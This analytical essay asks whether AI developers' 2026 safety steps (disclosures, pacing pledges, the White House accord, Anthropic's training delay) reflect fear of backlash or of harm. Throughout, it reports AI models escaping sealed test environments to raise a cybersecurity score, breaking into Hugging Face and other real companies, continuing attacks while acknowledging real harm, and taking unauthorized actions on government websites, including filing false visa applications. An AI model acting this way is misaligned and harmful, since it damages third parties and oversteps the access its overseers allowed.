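Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and the results were a little embarrassing for both companies. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about weapons and terrorist attacks. It also found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's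 own reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers.

The exercise is better evidence of cooperation than a promise would be, because each company let a direct competitor look for faults in its models and publish them. But the models were already on sale, so each company could have tested most of the other's products anyway, and neither revealed much about models still in development. Google, Meta and xAI didn't take part.

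A company that feared a backlash might test its rival's models to get early warning of trouble, and also to show legislators that developers could check one another without a law. The companies were still competing, however. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another group at OpenAI from its models, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute was unrelated to the safety exercise.

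### Grok's sexualized images

The January 2026 scandal was much worse for xAI. Users had discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images and post them publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations.

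Some of the blame spread to other companies when a group of US senators asked Meta, Snap, Reddit, TikTok and Google's parent company, as well as X, how they prevented sexualized deepfakes. Yet the biggest developers don't seem to have pressed xAI publicly or announced a joint standard. Google had an unusual chance to act because it runs the Android app store. Three senators asked it and Apple to remove X and Grok, but Google left both apps available. Removing a competitor's product could have brought an antitrust complaint, so we can't infer from Google's inaction how worried it was about a backlash.

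Altman did bring up the scandal, but as a retort to Musk. On January 20, after Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, Altman defended OpenAI's safeguards, criticized Tesla's Autopilot and added that he wouldn't "even start on some of the Grok decisions." A company that saw a rival's failure as the rival's problem would probably respond in roughly this way. They were also in the middle of a lawsuit, so their quarrel isn't typical of how AI companies treat each other.

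One reason may be that Grok's failure seemed to result from xAI's own choices. xAI had marketed Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, so rivals could reasonably expect the public to blame xAI in particular. An accident that could happen to any developer, like one that occurred that summer, is a better test of whether companies act on fear of a backlash.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

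On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs. The models were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack for several days.

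OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it kept updating through September, the company attributed the intrusion to misalignment, meaning that to solve a hard task, the models had used methods their developers didn't want. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

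As the backlash argument predicts, others in the industry pressed OpenAI to share what it had learned. A week after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) described pressure from security researchers, executives and nearly everyone else in AI. Hugging Face had by then published a 23-page account with OpenAI's help, and OpenAI promised a fuller report of its own, which it published in August. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also argued that AI safety required openness and broad access to AI, which his company provides.

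Other companies tried to influence regulation. On July 24, three days after the disclosure, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google added their names later. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, the worry behind the letter was that a government alarmed by the break-in might restrict open models, even though no open model had been responsible. Open models were three to six months behind the ones that carried out the attack, and users can sometimes remove the safeguards from open models.

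This is some of the best evidence that companies feared a backlash against more than the developer at fault. After an accident at one company, they expected bad rules for others and acted within days to prevent them, but they did so by lobbying. Many of the same companies announced an alliance on July 27 to build open-source tools for defending computers, which could make attacks less damaging. The alliance could also make open models look more useful to a government considering a ban.

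Nvidia and Meta had commercial reasons to defend open models before any accident, so the letter is better evidence that an accident affected when they spoke out than that it changed their views. Anthropic didn't sign. It may have thought that open models were too dangerous to defend, or seen little reason to help competitors that give their models away.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic also reacted within days, by looking for the same kind of failure in its own models. On July 23 it began reviewing old cybersecurity tests, found signs that models had reached the internet, and stopped all such tests that day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations. It notified Irregular, the security contractor that ran the tests, and tried to reach the three victims on July 27. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world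 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third model attacked a company's application but stopped after determining that it belonged to someone outside the exercise.

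Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, and the dates support that. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that calls for regulation had started by July 22, but this outside pressure was on OpenAI and the industry in general. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so nobody outside the company was about to expose them.

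It is harder to tell why Anthropic published the results. If it wanted to prevent a backlash against AI companies in general, announcing three more break-ins nine days after OpenAI's was risky. But once Anthropic had told Irregular and the victims, the story might have come out anyway, and publishing first let Anthropic explain it in its own words. Its lawyers would probably have urged it to tell the victims regardless of its other motives. OpenAI's accident also made the admission less damaging, because Anthropic's incidents looked mild by comparison.

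Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed ways its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. For example, OpenAI's models had escaped by finding a new vulnerability, while Anthropic's had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. These points were relevant but flattering, and a company trying to win over OpenAI's customers would have made the same ones.

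Anthropic also urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. A company would want this whether it feared a backlash or the next break-in, so it is hard to infer Anthropic's motive from its July response. The search itself is the strongest evidence that Anthropic was not acting only for show, since a company that wanted good publicity could have skipped the search and just criticized OpenAI.

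### A fourth incident and a harsher verdict

The first search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of tests with internet access. These included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in the first search. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reports that the company found no other case as severe.

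The September assessment was also more critical of the models than the July one. Anthropic now called their actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. After Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This weakened Anthropic's July suggestion that its models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in an exercise.

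Publishing a result that undercuts a company's own excuse is better evidence of sincerity than publishing the excuse, but by then Anthropic was less free to keep quiet because METR was going to see the transcripts. Britain's AI Security Institute had also raised the pressure by reporting on August 4 that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic couldn't blame that incident on a misconfiguration because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged.

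Amodei drew a lesson for the whole industry that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as the failure of one company, and that every frontier developer should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them." (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the incident, which he also cited as a reason to slow AI development.)

Amodei treated the accident as a shared problem because every developer's models might have the same faults. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The backlash argument also makes one company's accident everyone's problem, but Amodei wasn't talking about public anger.

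He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The idea didn't come from the incident, since Anthropic had already proposed outside evaluation in June. But Anthropic did more than ask for a rule, because it promised to go first.

### Meta and Google follow

In early August, Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). The comparison was accurate, but it also made Meta's failure sound ordinary. Once several developers have admitted the same mistake, admitting it does less harm to the next one.

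Google took longer to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May. It did so only on September 18, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. Irregular had also run these tests, and Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quoted it as saying that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google therefore seems to have known for at least seven weeks before confirming the incidents. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google of keeping them quiet for months.

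Google said it had made sure the three companies knew what had happened and had worked with Irregular to change the testing procedures. These steps matter more for safety than a press release, and Google may have taken them well before September. Google didn't consider Gemini's behavior misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic had stopped making that defense nine days earlier for somewhat similar incidents. But Google had a better case, because Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, while one of Anthropic's models had kept going.

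Information passed between competitors, partly because they had hired the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27, and Irregular told other developers by the end of the month. Some of them may well have learned through Anthropic's search that their own tests had gone wrong. If so, one company's precautions helped its rivals, possibly without any of them pressing the others to improve.

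Fear of a backlash, however strong it was, didn't lead these companies to make a fairly basic check in the months before July, until a rival's accident showed them what to look for. Anthropic's earliest known break-in was in January and Google's was in May, while OpenAI saw warning signs in May and carried on. Anthropic admitted that it could have caught the problem sooner by monitoring its tests as they ran or reading the records more carefully. The companies may have feared an accident less than some of their executives said, or perhaps they didn't expect a test of a model's hacking skills to become a real attack.

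The table compares the main disclosures with the pressure on each company at the time.

| Disclosure | When the company knew | When the public knew | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | July 24 | July 30 | General alarm about OpenAI, but no known threat to expose Anthropic |
| Meta's break-in | Not disclosed | Early August | After OpenAI and Anthropic had described similar incidents |
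| Anthropic's fourth break-in | August | September 9 | After the British report, with METR due to see the records |
| Google's three break-ins | Late July at the latest, by Irregular's account | September 18 | After a newspaper report |
| Anthropic's actions on government websites | Late September | October 9 | After officials demanded public disclosure |

The clearest cases are Anthropic's first search, which it ran before anyone forced it to act, and Google's confirmation, which came after it was pressured. The others are harder to classify because a report can take weeks to prepare and may be nearly finished before the pressure begins.

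### Did Anthropic report its October incidents late?

Anthropic's quick disclosure in July makes its October conduct more surprising. Its model had submitted one false visa application in May and 19 in August. The government said that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, but the company didn't contact the State Department until October 8. The incidents led the White House to order immediate reporting.

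Leaders of the White House task force responded that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Curi and colleagues published the leaders' full statement, which left little doubt about who had provoked it. Philadelphia police more bluntly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false homicide tip unacceptable.

In July, Anthropic took three days to start notifying victims after identifying the break-ins. In October it took at least a week, and possibly more than two. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of the later cases as minimal and the behavior as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. The State Department hadn't processed any of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems.

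A week or two may be a reasonable time to investigate a minor incident, and Anthropic had asked California for 15 days in 2024. But a government department would want to know quickly that someone had sent it false applications, even if the sender considered them harmless. The longer delay was in noticing the false applications. Anthropic's September search had found nothing as severe as the four break-ins. That could still be true, but readers might easily have thought it meant there was nothing else to report.

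Anthropic published its account on October 9, after the task force told it to be fully transparent with the public. The company didn't name the agencies, saying some had asked it not to and that doing so could expose weaknesses in their systems. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

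The White House order makes later disclosures harder to interpret. It requires companies to report incidents "immediately", without defining that in days, so a developer that reports one now may simply be complying. We will learn more from the checks it runs on its own models after a rival's accident, since the order sets no standard for how thoroughly companies must look for incidents.

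## Delays and limits that companies imposed on themselves

When a developer delays a model without being ordered to, it gives up money, so the delay is better evidence of what the company fears than an incident report that the White House requires. How much better depends on how much money the company gave up, how free it was to refuse, and whether its stated reason fits what it did.

### Promises from 2023 and later revisions

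On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models for serious dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased models from theft. President Biden said he would take executive action and work with Congress on legislation. The companies said their promises would last until regulations covered much the same subjects, so they knew when they signed that rules might be coming.

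The promises put little burden on the companies. Most covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and a company that broke one faced no set penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside experts to test their models. Fear of regulation may be why seven competitors signed the same document on the same day, but it doesn't explain the tests those two were already running.

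Companies can also take back promises they made voluntarily. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, but it also added regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors carried on.

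Anthropic loosened this pledge while its models were becoming more dangerous and the White House was trying to weaken state AI laws. The growing danger would have given a company concerned mainly about harm more reason to keep the pledge, so the change fits fear of legislation a little better. But Kaplan's reason is simpler, and a company worried about harm could share it, because a developer that stops alone may not make anyone safer.

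A California law, SB 53, may have been another reason. It took effect that January and lets the state fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, which made ambitious promises a legal risk. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic, but some companies will be tempted to promise less when their promises are legally enforceable.

OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that line. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July. It did deactivate and encrypt the research prototype involved, but it lost no sales by doing so, only a research tool, because it had never meant to release the prototype. OpenAI itself judges whether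 a model has reached the critical level, which makes the pledge much easier to keep.

### The calls for pacing on September 12

The companies' employees asked for a way to slow down before their chief executives did. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 people at the leading developers signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan reported that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but didn't yet ask any company to slow down.

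On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that a pause had made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risks greatly. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. The rest of his plan depended on agreement among companies in democratic countries and, later, among governments.

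His rivals responded quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman agreed with it an hour and a half later. That evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

These replies committed the three men to little or nothing. None of them announced a slower schedule that day. Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and he announced xAI less than four months later. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk also had a business reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic was a major customer for his data centers.

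Altman committed to a little more than the others. He promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he also said the company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He acknowledged that monitoring models and making a documented case for their safety would slow progress at significant cost, but said this was well worth it.

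Each leading company would lose much less from a slowdown that all of them joined than from slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Critics thought this was what attracted the companies to the idea. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had repeatedly warned that the leading companies could use a joint slowdown to preserve their lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

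Support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of fear, because a market leader could want one for profit. A company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. Late on September 12, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

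If a developer slowed down alone, that would be good evidence of its sincerity. But a developer that refused might still be sincere, because if it slowed down, its customers could move to a less careful rival, leaving the world no safer.

### OpenAI's postponed share offering

On the same Saturday, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quoted him calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety. He said the company had a lot of work to do on safety, alignment, and how the industry and governments could cooperate. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, also reported him saying he was happy to do this work as a private company.

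OpenAI may have given up very little by postponing its public offering. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was already leaning toward 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had tumbled after their debut. Markets were still unsettled in September. OpenAI could also raise money privately. By the end of that month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

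Altman may still have meant what he said. New shareholders can make it harder for a company to put safety ahead of profit, and he told Fortune that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business. But the decision to wait fails the counterfactual test, because OpenAI would quite likely have waited until 2027 even without a safety scare.

He did say the timing would depend partly on "what the moment is like in society with this technology," which suggests that public opinion matters. A company that expected hostility might well avoid selling shares during it, because the offering would go badly and the prospectus would give critics more material. A company that delayed for those reasons would be acting on fear of a backlash.

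Fear of a backlash may have stopped OpenAI from selling shares, but Anthropic, which had warned about AI most loudly, faced the same public mood and sold its shares in November.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

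1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

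The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord created no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding."

The accord asks for more outside checking than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did at first, but it too has no penalty for a company that falls short. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

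The companies were also under pressure to sign, although signing was described as voluntary. The president had invited them to the White House, and his administration had shut off one signer's models that June. They might have faced serious consequences for staying away, and signing required little of them.

When President Biden asked companies for commitments in 2023, he had also promised to pursue rules. Trump, by contrast, said on the morning the accord was signed that he would never "stifle" AI and would not support new restrictions. If the companies signed to prevent regulation, they were worried about Congress, the states or a later president. According to the accord, it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

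Zuckerberg gave a reason close to fear of a backlash. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord could build that confidence by making models safer or by making people feel better about them.

Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord didn't require anyone to slow down, which Sacks had dared two of the companies to do seventeen days earlier.

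### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted the time to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

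Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, listed the other steps. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its most advanced models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. It had held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model until it could do more testing. It had begun working with embedded outside evaluators, as Amodei had promised in September.

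The delay probably cost Anthropic substantial revenue. At its third-quarter rate, the company was taking in about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model raised that by 10%, a figure invented for illustration, releasing it six weeks later would cost about $775 million. Amodei argued that six weeks matters a great deal when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and investors who had just bought them had little reason to welcome the news.

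The delay could have hurt Anthropic less than this suggests. The company kept selling its existing models and continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Outsiders also never knew the original schedule, so they couldn't tell if a developer was describing an ordinary delay in training as a safety measure. The embedded evaluators might be able to check, which is a good reason to want them.

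No known order required the delay, and Amodei said that it didn't follow any security incident or credible fear of one. The pause in releases is easier to connect with the government, but a company would hold back its next models until it could block misuse more reliably whether it feared another order like the one in June or the misuse itself.

Some critics thought the steps were much too small. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, wants developers to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports projections in which the six-week pause delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thought this figure was slightly too low.

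Lifland was more impressed by another of Anthropic's promises, which is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland projected that keeping this rule throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommended legislating a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland projected would cause delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

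These projections are uncertain outputs of a model, but they illustrate how a delay can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and barely slow the technology. Such a delay would still be evidence of a motive, much as education is evidence of ability in Spence's example. The projections don't measure whether Anthropic used the six weeks for the stated purpose of making its next model safer.

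### What OpenAI, Google and xAI did

The table compares what the four companies said and did between September 12 and November 30.

| Company | Public support for limits | Steps that could cost it money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two essays; the accord | Embedded evaluators; held-back releases; six-week training delay; staff moved to safety work |
| OpenAI | Altman's agreement; the accord; a November memo | Halted one model's rollout; postponed its share offering; promised to admit evaluators |
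| Google | Hassabis's agreement; the accord; support for a global pact | No comparable delay publicly known |
| xAI | Musk's agreement; the accord | No comparable delay publicly known |

OpenAI has the strongest record after Anthropic. In August, before the September outcry, it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. On September 28 it stopped the rollout of a new model for safety reasons. The next day, Altman came closer than most executives have to giving public alarm as a reason for restraint. He told CNBC that pacing sometimes meant "not training a model," and that OpenAI needed to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety."

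OpenAI was less cautious about other products that day. Basu recounted that it introduced a series of them meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Reporters usually ask a company for comment before publishing such a story, so OpenAI may have known about it when it halted the rollout. If so, fear of bad publicity could have affected the decision, but the model may simply have been unsafe.

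On November 30, Altman and Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The proposal would restrict OpenAI only if others accepted it, so it is weaker evidence than the halted rollout. But Brockman signed it even though he was a main donor to Leading the Future, which wanted to block state AI laws.

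Google's public contribution that day was smaller. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Rojas observed that Google had kept updating its models frequently. Google may have delayed work privately. A company that did so only because it feared the danger would have no need to announce it, but one that wanted to calm the public would want people to know.

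### Why the timing doesn't separate fear of rules from fear of harm

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of misaligned models could behave. He didn't list hostile laws or angry voters as a reason. His essay describes the public as people who deserve more time to decide how society should use AI.

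We have some reason to believe him. In June, before the incident, Anthropic had published research on how much of its code its own models were writing and warned that the world lacked the tools to slow this process down. But a company that feared a backlash probably wouldn't say so in an essay like this, because slowing down to avoid regulation sounds selfish, so his silence about a backlash is weak evidence that the company didn't fear one.

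The timing is consistent with both motives. In the week before the essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. Legislators were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session and act on AI, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's "only route to avoid a crackdown that's not on its terms."

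That is a reporter's inference, but a plausible one. However, the Hugging Face incident had made both the danger and the politics worse, so fear of either could have prompted the call for a slowdown. If 60% of companies that feared harsh rules would have made that call in September, and 60% of companies that feared the harm itself would have too, the call doesn't favor either explanation, no matter how close it came to the election. Fear of rules would be the better explanation if voters had turned on AI over something like electricity prices and a developer had then delayed a model that was no more dangerous than the last one.

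Federal regulation was also a less immediate threat than the public debate suggested. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and that the House speaker was largely deferring to him. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked why anyone expected a Congress that couldn't pass a budget to deal with AI. A developer that only wanted to avoid new rules that autumn could have sided with the president, but Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for more oversight.

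The companies could still have feared what a later Congress would do. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment," which resembles the companies' warning about laws written in a panic. After the Democratic gains in November, the next Congress was only weeks away, so Anthropic's training delay also came while both pressures were rising.

How Anthropic used its restraint is more informative than when it acted. The polluters in the model by Maxwell and colleagues limit themselves to prevent a law, whereas Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as a demonstration of the legislation he wanted Congress to pass and argued that only a law could make every developer comply. This counts against the idea that Anthropic slowed down to prevent regulation altogether, but it is consistent with wanting a moderate law instead of a ban like the one Sanders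 proposed.

Sacks replied to the November essay by calling its legislative plan regulatory capture. But by then Anthropic had done part of what he had dared it to do in September, even though no law required it and there was no sign that Google or xAI would follow.

### Recruits, customers and employees

In his second essay, Amodei also offers a commercial explanation for restraint. He wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He claimed that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He said customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top."

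If he is right, Anthropic would have reason to be careful even without any threat from legislatures, and its restraint costs less than it appears to, because better recruits and more loyal customers make up for some of the lost money. He insists that Anthropic has still given up revenue or much of its lead at many points. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways outsiders can't easily see. He also worries that job candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could give its rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

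Current employees may matter more than recruits. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. A company whose researchers might quit has a reason to delay a training run even if its executives don't fear an accident or Congress. But the resignation in September helped set off public and congressional outrage, so a company may keep its worried employees content partly because it fears what the public will hear if they leave.
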